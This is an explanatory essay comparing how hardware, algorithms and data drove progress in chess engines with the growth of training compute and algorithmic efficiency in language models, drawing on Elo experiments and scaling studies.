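# What drives progress in AI research, compared with chess engines and other earlier technologies

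## Why compare AI research with the history of chess engines?

A chess engine is a program that picks moves by searching through possible continuations and scoring the positions it reaches. The earliest complete programs, in the 1950s, played about as well as a human beginner. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Few branches of artificial intelligence (AI) have such a long record, and chess also has a rating scale that has changed little in half a century. People trying to predict how fast AI will improve have often looked to chess for evidence.

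General AI is AI built to do a wide range of tasks, as today's large language models are. The history of chess engines may help estimate how long such a system, once it can match an unremarkable person, will take to match the best people. Chess programs took about four decades to make the equivalent progress. That figure may have little bearing on general AI if chess engines and general AI have different drivers, meaning inputs or conditions whose increase makes a technology improve faster.

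### How a chess engine works

In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan divides a chess engine into three parts: a representation of the board that generates the legal moves, an evaluation, and a search. The evaluation scores a position, usually in hundredths of a pawn. A knight or bishop counts for 300 to 350, a rook for about 500, and a queen for 850 to 1,000. The program then adjusts the total for factors such as mobility, weak pawns, and king safety. For most of the history of computer chess, people wrote these rules by hand.

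A score for the current position is a poor guide if a queen is about to be captured, so the engine looks ahead. It generates every legal move, every reply to each of those, and so on down to some depth, then scores the final positions. Using a procedure called minimax, it works back from these scores, giving each earlier position the highest score among the positions that can follow if it is the engine's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's. The engine then plays the move that leads to the highest score.

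The tree grows very fast. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, by the historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011), takes 38 legal moves per turn and 84 turns per game as typical, which gives more than 10^130 lines of play. Engines therefore need to skip most of the tree, and the best-known way to do this is alpha–beta pruning. Suppose an engine has found that one move guarantees a score of 3, and then finds a reply to a second move that holds it to 2. The second move is already worse than the first, so the engine can drop it without looking at the opponent's other replies. If the engine examines good moves early, pruning reduces the number of positions it must search from roughly ℓ^d to (√ℓ)^d, where ℓ is the number of legal moves and d the depth. With 36 legal moves and a depth of eight, it gets the same answer from 1.7 million positions instead of 2.8 trillion.

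With alpha–beta pruning, searching each extra level of depth takes about six times as much computation as the last. Later methods, which search unpromising moves less deeply and accept some risk of missing something, brought that factor below two, according to Regan. Doubling a computer's speed lets it search about 0.4 of a level deeper in the same time when the factor is six, but a whole level deeper when it is two. So the contributions of hardware and algorithms are hard to separate even in a case as simple as this.

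### How a machine learning model is trained

A machine learning model gets its behavior from training instead of from rules written by programmers. The model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out more or less random. The training program feeds in an example, compares the output with a target, and measures the error. It then calculates which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this an enormous number of times. For a large language model, the example is a stretch of text and the target is the next word or fragment of a word. Developers usually add further training that rewards answers that people prefer or that pass a program's checks.

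Chess engines have since become partly machine learning systems. In August 2020 the developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, added NNUE, a small neural network that runs fast on ordinary processors and scores positions in place of the hand-written rules. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, they trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth and kept the engine's alpha–beta search. The argument about general AI draws on the four decades before this change.

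### Compute, algorithmic efficiency and Elo

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a program. A traditional chess engine uses its compute during the game, whereas a language model needs a large amount once, in training, and then a smaller amount each time somebody uses it.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and algorithmic progress is a rise in that efficiency. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring efficiency in chess by the compute an engine needs to reach a given level of play. If a new engine needs a hundredth of the compute an old one needed, efficiency has risen a hundredfold. Regan mentions a 2014 experiment in which an engine on a smartphone soundly beat a ten-year-old engine on hardware fifty times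 as fast, which implies a gain of more than fiftyfold in a decade. However, the measured gain depends on the level of play chosen. Programmers design newer engines for bigger computers, so their advantage over old engines tends to look larger at a high level than at a low one.

Playing strength itself has a standard unit. The Elo rating is a scale on which the difference between two players predicts their score against each other, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by d points, then

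expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A player with a 100-point lead has an expected score of 0.64, and one with a 400-point lead has 0.91. The International Chess Federation (FIDE, 2023) uses a table instead of the formula, with values of 0.64 and 0.92. Only rating differences are meaningful, and every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A beginner is rated around 800, a master 2,200, and a grandmaster 2,500 or more. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882.

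### Grace's argument from chess

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the history and likely course of AI, made the argument from chess in January 2015. She was answering the view that AI will go from the level of a dull person to that of a genius almost at once, because all human brains have nearly the same design and the distance between the two therefore seems tiny. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* illustrates this view with a diagram by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the "village idiot" and Einstein stand almost side by side on a long scale of minds.

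*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) argues that the similarity of human brains tells us little about how fast AI will pass through the human range. It compares human brains to a yard full of rocket cars, some of which reach hundreds of miles per hour while others barely crawl because something in them has broken. Repairing a slow one might take an afternoon, but that doesn't mean an inventor whose first car has just reached walking pace is an afternoon away from a rocket car. Similarly, harmful mutations could produce a wide spread of human ability whether or not intelligence is hard to design.

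That reply removes a reason to expect a fast crossing but gives no reason to expect a slow one. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) therefore looks at how long past crossings took. Chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating Kasparov. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) later put the figure at 49 years, though its sources for the early ratings were poor. Go programs seemed to be moving at a similar pace, backgammon took about two decades, and progress in machine translation and driving also looked gradual.

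Grace extended this reasoning to general AI by arguing that a system made of many narrow skills, each passing slowly through the human range at a different time, would probably not improve much faster as a whole. She added that it wasn't clear why a more general method should progress faster than a narrow one. Much of the argument depends on this second point, because if a single underlying ability improves many skills together, they no longer pass through the human range at scattered times, and the whole system improves at the pace of that ability. Chess is evidence about that pace only if the same kinds of inputs drive progress in both chess and the underlying ability.

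A commenter under Grace's post pointed out that strong chess players are both talented and very thoroughly trained, so the gap in skill between beginners and champions may come largely from practice. The human range in general intelligence could be much narrower when practice is held constant. AI Impacts also noted that general intelligence might behave differently from chess skill because training matters less to it.

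### Two reasons the comparison might fail

Grace herself gave two reasons to doubt that general AI would progress as the board games had. One is that faster hardware may have produced most of the progress in chess and Go, whereas better algorithms or more training data may produce most of the progress in general AI. Researchers have since measured several of the quantities this claim depends on.

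Her other reason was that the methods people use to think might gain much more from scale than chess algorithms do. Chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware, while a very rough calculation suggested that human brains gain something like 300 points per doubling in size. By the Elo formula, a program with twice the hardware would have an expected score of 0.54 to 0.59 per game against its former self, and a player with twice the brain size would have an expected score of 0.85. If hardware matters a lot relative to software and AI came to work as people do, it might pass through the human range faster than chess programs did.

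The figure of 300 comes from a chain of estimates. The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10% of the average, so doubling brain size is an increase of roughly seven standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. Brain size and intelligence have a correlation of about 1/3, so this increase corresponds to a little over two standard deviations of intelligence. Grace took the figure of 300 chess points for that gain from a book by the chess writer Jonathan Levitt, and called the estimate unjustified. It would follow if each standard deviation of intelligence moved chess strength by half a standard deviation, or about 150 points.

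Both correlations now look too high. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) pooled 86 studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) also found an average correlation of 0.24 between cognitive ability and chess skill, but Grace's argument requires about 0.5. With these two values, the same arithmetic gives about 120 points per doubling. For adults, Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.11 between chess skill and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Using that value lowers the result to about 55 points, which is within the range for chess programs.

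These lower numbers aren't very reliable either. Chess players may vary less in intelligence than the public does, which would weaken the correlation among them and make the estimate too low. More seriously, nobody has a brain seven standard deviations larger than average, and a correlation between people doesn't show how extra brain tissue would affect any one of them. The figure for chess engines also varies. According to a reply under Christiano's post, engines gain around 300 points per doubling of compute when they have very little, and only about 30 per doubling some ten doublings later. So the contrast between 300 and 30 to 60 can't support a forecast. The underlying question is still a good one, and it is easier to answer by measuring how machine learning systems respond to more compute than by reasoning from brains.

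### Is chess an untypical case?

Christiano wanted to know how easy it is to improve software, and chose chess because its history is unusually long and its performance measure unusually clear and consistent. A commenter objected that these features make chess a bad sample, because a problem has a long history of improvement only if nobody solved it quickly, and a smooth record only if no breakthrough interrupted it. The chess record is smooth; AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 worth more than ten years of earlier progress. In other fields, the commenter wrote, a single paper has cut the compute a problem needs by twenty orders of magnitude, while in others nearly all the improvement came from hardware. The chess result would therefore be close to useless without some argument for where general AI belongs between those extremes.

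The history of the field partly supports the objection. Early researchers picked chess partly for its clear rules, and it also had competitions, enthusiasts and good records of play. Ensmenger argues that the choice then shaped the research. Programs that searched deeply won tournaments, so researchers concentrated on deep search, and their work yielded few ideas useful elsewhere.

Christiano conceded that progress on board games started early because there was an obvious simple thing to try, but he didn't think this made them uninformative. He knew of very few cases in which a sudden breakthrough transformed a problem that people already cared about. The commenter had described chess programming as a slow accumulation of little tricks, and Christiano answered that machine learning is too. He mainly argued that we can learn from several imperfect cases. If doubling research effort doubles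 performance in a few different fields, that is some evidence that it will do so in the next one, while finding that such returns are rare should make us more sceptical of anyone who predicts them for AI. He said he would be happy to offer similar prizes for studies of algorithms that factor large numbers or test whether a number is prime.

Compute, the search for better algorithms, data, competition, coordination and research effort may drive progress in both chess engines and machine learning. General AI may have two more drivers, its usefulness for many kinds of work and its ability to do some of the research that improves it.

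## How much of chess engines' progress came from faster computers?

Grace (2013) estimated how much of the improvement in chess programs came from hardware in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. The best programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Her estimates of hardware's contribution were very noisy but consistent with about half. Go programs had improved by about one stone (the unit of handicap in Go) a year for three decades, and hardware seemed to account for about half of that too.

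*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes how she got these figures. She estimated from the literature how much a program improves when its computer doubles in speed, multiplied that by the number of doublings, and attributed the rest of the improvement to software. The result depends heavily on the estimated gain per doubling.

One source for that number was a set of 1970s tests in which Ken Thompson played versions of his chess machine Belle against each other, changing only their speed. Each extra level of search added about 200 Elo points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. An extra level took about six times the computation, so 200 points per level comes to about 77 per doubling of computation. The tests also suggest why chess ratings rose in a fairly straight line while computers improved exponentially. *On the Impact of Information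 Technologies on Society* (2012) explains that each extra level multiplies the computation needed but raises the rating by a roughly fixed amount.

Historical records are much harder to interpret than tests like these. Between 1978 and 1989 the best programs also gained about 200 points for each level that faster hardware added to their search. Taken at face value, this means better software contributed nothing, which Grace found implausible. In 2008 the top rating on a Swedish list jumped when the list moved to faster computers and a new engine, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Deep Rybka 3 produced a similar jump on lists that had kept their old hardware.

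### Bigger computers, better software, and software for bigger computers

Subtracting hardware's contribution from the total assumes that gains from hardware and software simply add up. Christiano thought there were three things to separate: bigger computers, better software, and software better suited to bigger computers. For example, a search technique may help only when an engine can examine millions of positions per move. It counts as software progress because somebody had to invent it, but it would have been useless on the computers of twenty years earlier.

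*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes two matches between an old engine and a new one. In the first, the old engine runs on the hardware of its own time, and the experimenter finds out how little compute the new engine needs to beat it. This measures how much better the software has become at the job the old engine was built for. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter finds out how much compute the old engine needs to catch up. This result also includes the gains from adapting software to bigger computers.

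In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new engine can win on old hardware with 1% of the compute, while the old engine would need 10,000 times the modern hardware to compete. These results would mean that software has improved a hundredfold at the old scale, and that adaptation to modern hardware accounts for another factor of a hundred. He wanted the first figure because he was trying to predict the effect of putting far more research into software. That figure would be somewhat too low if programmers had stopped trying to make engines play well on small computers.

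### Crafty in 1995 and 2010

Bob Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, measured how much its software had improved between 1995 and 2010. *Final results* (2010) reports 30,000-game runs of the 1995 and 2010 versions against the same opponents on the same computer. The newer version was 360 Elo points stronger.

To estimate the gain from hardware, he compared a 90 MHz Pentium from 1995, on which Crafty examined 20,000 positions a second, with a six-core desktop from 2010. The desktop was a little over 1,000 times as fast after he allowed for the inefficiency of splitting a search between processors, so he counted ten doublings. The old version lost 76 points when its thinking time was halved and another 88 when it was halved again. Using 80 points per doubling, he estimated that hardware had added 800 points, about two-thirds of the improvement. He didn't much trust either total but expected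 the ratio to hold.

Don Dailey, who worked on the rival engine Komodo, drew the opposite conclusion from Hyatt's tests. In *Crafty tests show that Software has advanced more*, he pointed out that Crafty was no longer close to the best. Two versions of it had finished third and fourth in a 1996 championship, but by 2010 it was about 300 points behind Rybka. Dailey added those points to an interim result of 377 and got 677 for software. At 60 points per doubling in speed, computers would have had to become about 2,500 times faster to add as much, and Hyatt estimated at that stage that they had become 1,500 times faster.

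They also argued about which computers to compare. Dailey objected that in 1995 people could buy machines much faster than a 90 MHz Pentium. Hyatt replied that nearly everyone in computer chess had used an Intel PC, and that if rare and expensive machines counted, he could pick a supercomputer and find no hardware improvement at all.

Dailey seems to be right about Rybka, since the question is about the best engines, not Crafty. Adding his 300 points to Hyatt's 360 puts the gain from software at 660 points. Ten doublings of computer speed then account for 55% of the total gain if each adds 80 points, and 48% if each adds 60. Both figures are close to Grace's estimate of half.

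### A modern engine on old hardware

In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, tested how a modern engine would have played on old computers. He used Stockfish 8, from 2016, which had a rating of 3,302 when it examined about 17.5 million positions per move. He had it play a copy of itself that got half the time, calculated the rating difference from the score, and repeated this until he had halved the compute twelve times.

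The first halving of compute lowered the engine's rating by 14 Elo points, and the next three lowered it by 20, 28 and 35. The last three took off 277, 201 and 335. The losses didn't grow smoothly, even though Hippke played 1,000 games per step in the second half of the series, but they were clearly larger overall when the engine had less compute to begin with. The first 64-fold cut in compute lowered the rating by 272 points, and the second lowered it by 1,127.

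To turn speeds into dates, he looked up how fast Stockfish 8 runs on processors that cost less than $1,000 when new. It examines about 6,200 positions a second on a Pentium from 1995, 127,000 on a Pentium III from 1999, and 71 million on a processor from 2021. He concluded that it would have played at about Kasparov's level on a PC from 1997. Actual PC engines didn't reach that level until around 2006.

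These dates are rough. In an earlier version of the experiment, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a PC from 1994. He inferred the speed of old computers from general processor benchmarks, but later thought it better to measure Stockfish's speed directly. Even the later speeds for the 1990s could be wrong by a factor of a few. Stockfish might also have run faster if someone had rewritten it for those processors.

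The smartphone match that Regan mentions is a similar test, but weaker evidence. In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) reported that the phone's engine, Komodo 8, won four games and drew two against Deep Shredder 10, an engine from 2006. Silver stopped at six games because he had to enter the moves by hand, and he was writing for ChessBase, which sold Komodo.

A forum test, *Some fun with Komodo 8*, suggests where the savings came from. Komodo 8 and the 2002 engine Shredder 6 were about equal over 100 games when both searched ten levels deep. Komodo examined an average of 64,000 positions to reach that depth, while Shredder examined 2.3 million. So searching to the same depth gave about the same strength of play as before, but the newer engine skipped far more of the search tree.

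### How the level of play changes the answer

Suppose programmers find an improvement that adds 200 Elo points at any speed, and computers also become eight times as fast. In Hippke's ratings for Stockfish 8, an eightfold speedup at the slow end of the series raises a rating of 1,903 by 813 points, so hardware would supply 80% of the combined gain. At the fast end, the same speedup adds only 62 points, from 3,240 to 3,302, and hardware would supply 24%.

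The measured gain in algorithmic efficiency changes as well. The same 200-point improvement by the programmers is equivalent to a computer 1.5 times as fast at the slow end, and about 30 times as fast at the fast end. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that measured algorithmic progress in language models also depends on the amount of compute.

Early engines ran at the slow end of this range and modern ones run at the fast end, so hardware probably mattered more in the early decades of computer chess than it does now. A single percentage for the whole history would not show this change.

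### An old engine on new hardware

For Christiano's other match, Hippke wanted a strong engine from the 1990s. The obvious choice, Fritz, couldn't communicate with modern testing software, so he used Rebel 6. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) reports that Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish. Stockfish was clearly much stronger, but the difference can't be measured from a match with no draws. Based on the engines' published ratings, Rebel 6 would draw about one game in 2,200, and Hippke didn't have the computing time to collect enough draws.

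In a comparison of two versions of Stockfish, Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those eight years, processors sold for under $1,000 became about eight times as fast at running the engine. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the compute closed 189 points of the rating gap between the versions.

The total gap was 379 points on a list that rates many different engines, but 631 in the Stockfish developers' own tests, which match new versions against old ones. Hippke therefore concluded that compute, which contributed 189 points, explained 50% of the progress by the first measure and 30% by the second. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) points out that an Elo rating has a fixed meaning only within the group of players who produced it. Games between versions of one engine tend to exaggerate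 the improvement, which makes the hardware's share look smaller.

Both percentages are too high. The lists compare the two versions on equal hardware, so the gap of 379 or 631 points measures software alone, and the gain from faster computers should be added to it. Doing that lowers hardware's share to 33% or 23%. Counting doublings of compute instead of rating points gives hardware a share of three-eighths, or 38%, because the improvement in software was worth five doublings (32 times the compute) and hardware supplied three more.

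Hippke tested only fast games, with at most 30 seconds for the whole game, and assumed that slower ones would give similar results. Stockfish's developers had also tested most of their changes in fast games, so the newer version may look particularly good at that speed. Stockfish 13 also had a neural network, whose training examples took a lot of compute to produce. Christiano had asked experimenters to leave out knowledge of this kind if the makers of the old engine couldn't have afforded the compute to produce it, because otherwise the test would overstate what programmers had achieved.

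These estimates of hardware's share range from about a quarter to two-thirds, though they cover different periods and use different methods. They count against the idea that chess engines improved almost entirely because computers got faster. If engines had improved that way, Grace's first reason for setting the chess record aside would be much stronger.

### Deep Blue's special-purpose chips

The human lead in chess is usually said to have ended in 1997 with Deep Blue, a computer that used custom chess chips. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), Deep Blue began as a hardware project, when Feng-hsiung Hsu wanted to see whether he could design a chip to generate chess moves. A chess chip has circuits built to generate and score positions, which takes many separate instructions on a general-purpose processor.

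The 1997 version of Deep Blue had 480 of these chips. Each could search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*), and the whole machine searched about 200 million per second, roughly a fifth of the chips' combined capacity. That was still 10,000 times as many positions per second as the chess program Crafty searched on a 1995 Pentium.

Hsu thought a redesigned chip could search about 30 million positions per second, which might be enough for a desktop PC to beat the world champion. Better programs running on ordinary processors did this first. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that the cost of the computers used for top-level chess peaked in 1996 and 1997 and then fell.

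Some of the computing power behind chess engines' progress came from cheaper chips, and some came from IBM paying for a special machine. Without that machine, Kasparov or his successor might have stayed ahead until 2005 or 2006, when PC engines passed the human champions. Engines would then have taken almost five decades, instead of four, to go from beginner to champion.

### Computing power in five fields

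Thompson and colleagues also tried to measure how much computing power had contributed to chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field, they collected records of systems' performance and computing power use, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope is the improvement associated with a tenfold increase in computing power. They treated R², the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for, as the share that computing power explains.

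| Field | Measure of performance | Change with ten times the computing power | Share explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 | 49% | 104 |
| Weather prediction | Error in temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | −0.30 to −0.36 °F | 73–94% | 18–22 |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | +6.7 | 87% | 5 |
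| Oil exploration (BP) | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells | +43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

"The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power" attributes half or more of the improvement in fields including chess, Go and weather prediction to computing power. Steady gains needed exponential growth in computing power, which rose by 38% a year in chess, 51% in weather prediction and 95% in Go. If chips stopped getting cheaper, the cost of each further gain would therefore rise very quickly.

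The 88% for chess is well above the share that the experiments with engines suggest. One reason is that Thompson and colleagues count as hardware the changes in algorithms that programmers needed to use bigger computers, which are Christiano's third component.

A more serious problem is that computing power and software were both improving throughout the period. Fitting a line to performance and computing power alone attributes to hardware any software improvements made at the same time, just as hardware seemed to account for all the progress from 1978 to 1989. Thompson and colleagues answer that people in these fields have shown by experiment that computing power improves results. For example, the US weather agency can let a calculation that normally has to finish in one hour run for two, and see whether the forecast gets better. Such tests are good evidence that more computing power helps,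 but they don't show that it produced 88% of the gains in chess.

An appendix to their paper includes a stricter test, comparing changes in performance with changes in computing power. In Go, a tenfold increase in computing power still went with a gain of 209 points, but the share explained by computing power fell to 24%. In chess, the gain fell from 242 points to 93, and the share explained fell to 3%. In weather prediction, the effect remained statistically significant only for three-day forecasts.

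This makes a large difference to the estimate for chess. Programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year while their computing power grew by 38% a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase, the extra computing power would account for about 34 of those points, but at 93 it would account for only 13, or about a third. The estimate of 93 has a wide margin of error and may well be too low. Programmers can take years to exploit new hardware, as Thompson and colleagues note, and errors in the figures for individual programs distort the estimate more when it is based only on changes.

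The evidence from proteins and oil is thinner. Out of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five included enough information to work out the computing power used. Rosetta@home, which runs protein calculations on volunteers' computers, is a useful comparison because it increased computing power without otherwise changing the method. On the hardest proteins, a tenfold increase improved the results by no more than 3%, so most of the 6.7 points in the table probably came from better methods introduced alongside the bigger computers. The oil figures cover only BP, since the data for three other companies were too sparse or too odd to use. Thompson and colleagues also removed the long-term trend from these figures, so the 85% is a share of what remained.

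Go has the lowest share in the table, and its history shows how closely hardware and algorithms can depend on each other. In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many games from a position and uses the results to decide which moves to examine further. It made Go programs much stronger and could make good use of extra computing power. Two years later MoGo's creators ran their program on supercomputers, and spending on Go hardware rose sharply. Spending reached a new peak in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol using roughly 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue.

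## How much of machine learning's progress came from more computing power?

The compute used to train AI models has grown much faster than computing power did in chess. Computers for top-level chess became about 38% more powerful each year, while training compute for notable AI models grew about 4.1-fold a year, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Developers were improving their algorithms at the same time, so the contributions of compute and algorithms are as hard to separate as they are in chess.

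Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as Grace did for chess programs, by working out how much the growth in compute should have improved performance and crediting the rest to better algorithms. Economists measure technological progress in much the same way, as the growth in output that extra workers and machines don't explain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write the usual assumption as

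C = A · T

where C is an index of capabilities, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If capabilities on this index rise 60-fold while training compute rises tenfold, algorithmic efficiency must have risen sixfold.

That sixfold rise is a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to match the benefit of a better method. Researchers can sometimes measure this gain directly. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reports that the training compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, a compute-equivalent gain of 44.

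In the best-known study of language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analyzed hundreds of models and estimated that algorithmic efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. People often quote this as threefold a year, although 22,000 over eleven years is closer to 2.5-fold. Measured in factors of ten, algorithmic efficiency grew by 4.3 and training compute by about seven, so compute supplied a little over 60% of the total, which is near the top of the range for chess engines.

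The estimate has the same weakness as the chess regressions, because newer models usually had both more compute and better algorithms. Parker Whitfill (2025) argued that correcting for this kind of bias could reduce the estimated gain about tenfold.

### Removing improvements one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT looked for the individual improvements that should add up to 22,000. In a small modern language model with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent. Each time, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss (its error in predicting text).

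Most of the gains were small. The largest, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the network's internal numbers before each processing step instead of after it. A newer procedure for adjusting the parameters gave a 1.67-fold gain, a better way of representing word order gave 1.44-fold, and a different formula inside each artificial neuron gave 1.17-fold. Changing how the size of the parameter adjustments varies during training made less than a 5% difference.

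Gundlach and colleagues also compared the complete modern model with an LSTM, the type of network that most language researchers used before 2017. If the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, are multiplied together, the modern model should be 21.7 times as efficient. It was actually 7.9 times as efficient. They compare this to cars, where a Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. If the same is true of language models, replacing parts one by one makes each improvement look more important than it was.

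Some improvements were too hard to test in such small models, so their effects are taken from published estimates. Mixture-of-experts networks, which use only part of the network for each word, give about a twofold gain. Better training data gives perhaps threefold, and better ways of splitting text into fragments give about 1.6-fold. These bring the total gain to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000.

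### An advantage that grows with compute

The missing gains might appear only in bigger models. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes. An LSTM processes text in order and keeps a running summary of it. A Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, can refer directly to any earlier word.

Transformers and LSTMs both improved with more compute, but the Transformer improved faster. No model can predict text perfectly, so some of the loss can never be removed. The removable part fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. Because of this difference, halving the removable loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a Transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM.

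The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its advantage grows with compute. That advantage rises from 7.9-fold at the small end to 29-fold at a lower loss, and to about 77-fold at the compute that notable models used in 2017. The gains from later refinements to the Transformer were smaller and changed little with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four of these refinements at once, the older version needed only 1.33 times as much compute, and its exponent was almost the same, at −0.089.

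The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase on a larger model. With ten times the compute, their rule makes the model about 5.4 times as large and the training text only 1.9 times as long. In 2022 a DeepMind team working on a model called Chinchilla found that both should grow at about the same rate, which means each would grow roughly 3.2-fold with the same increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the earlier rule wasted little compute at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested and more as models grew. They couldn't tell how many developers had followed that rule, so this part of their history only calculates how much compute the change would save those who had.

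They then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, replacing LSTMs with Transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the better division of compute gives 3.7-fold, and everything else gives 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total.

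This is a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in these tests had 29 million parameters and would have needed roughly 2 × 10^17 operations. The fitted curves start at 10^16 operations, so they cover a range of about 20-fold and are extended by roughly another 60,000-fold. If the difference between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller than measured, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the results at 10^16 operations held fixed. LSTMs might also scale better than these tests suggest, since researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers and never put the same effort into large LSTMs.

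The curves fit the small models closely, so the finding that Transformers scale better than LSTMs is much better supported than the figure of 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes also remained the largest part of the gain in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried. The figure of 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and Whitfill's correction alone would more than account for that difference.

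Gundlach and colleagues' account seems to understate progress since the Transformer. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to the loss of OpenAI's GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain any of this. Better data may explain much of it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, consider data the larger source of recent gains, and Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it.

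### Would algorithms keep improving without more compute?

If the advantage of a better method grows with compute, the usual formula C = A · T is wrong, because it treats a gain in algorithmic efficiency as equally useful at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) · T

Here min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. If A is 100 and T is 10, capabilities are 10 × 10, or 100. Making the algorithms ten times better changes nothing, because A is already larger than T. Using ten times the compute with the original algorithms raises capabilities to 100 × 100, or 10,000.

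In this case, someone who assumed the usual formula would see capabilities rise 100-fold with only ten times the compute and record a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, even though nobody had changed the algorithms. Something similar can happen with real models. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, all built in the same way. Their algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it stays constant at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

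The extreme formula also implies that if compute stopped growing, capabilities would stop at T², however good the algorithms became. A company that suddenly got much better at inventing algorithms would not benefit until it had bigger computers.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because growing compute made those methods the ones worth finding. Developers with a fixed amount of compute would have little reason to look for an algorithm that needs a thousand times more, and could not test whether it worked. They would look for ways to do more with small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

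The reply is plausible but hard to test, because compute has been growing throughout modern machine learning. It does show that the past record isn't enough to predict what would happen under a long freeze. Researchers might need time to change direction, and nobody knows how many good small-scale methods there are to find.

Like machine learning researchers, chess programmers wrote software for computers that kept getting faster. For language models, figures from Gundlach and colleagues allow a rough version of Christiano's three-way split. They estimate that algorithms improved only 20-fold in total at 10^16 operations, about the scale of notable models in 2013, but 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023. Those gains are 1.3 and 3.5 factors of ten, so 2.2 factors of ten appeared only with bigger computers. Compute grew by seven factors of ten. Bigger computers therefore account for about two-thirds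 of the total improvement, software suited to them for a fifth, and software that would have helped at the old scale for an eighth.

Chess software seems to have gained more at the old scale. Hippke's test suggested that Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov on a PC about nine years before PC engines actually did, whereas a 20-fold gain equals only about two years of growth in training compute, partly because training compute was growing so fast. Grace had doubted the comparison with chess because hardware might matter less for general AI, but the evidence from language models up to 2023 suggests that it matters more.

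### Estimates for more recent models

Epoch AI has since tried to isolate the effect of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. It then compares models within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in each family were trained with the same algorithms and data but different amounts of compute, so the differences in their scores show the effect of compute alone.

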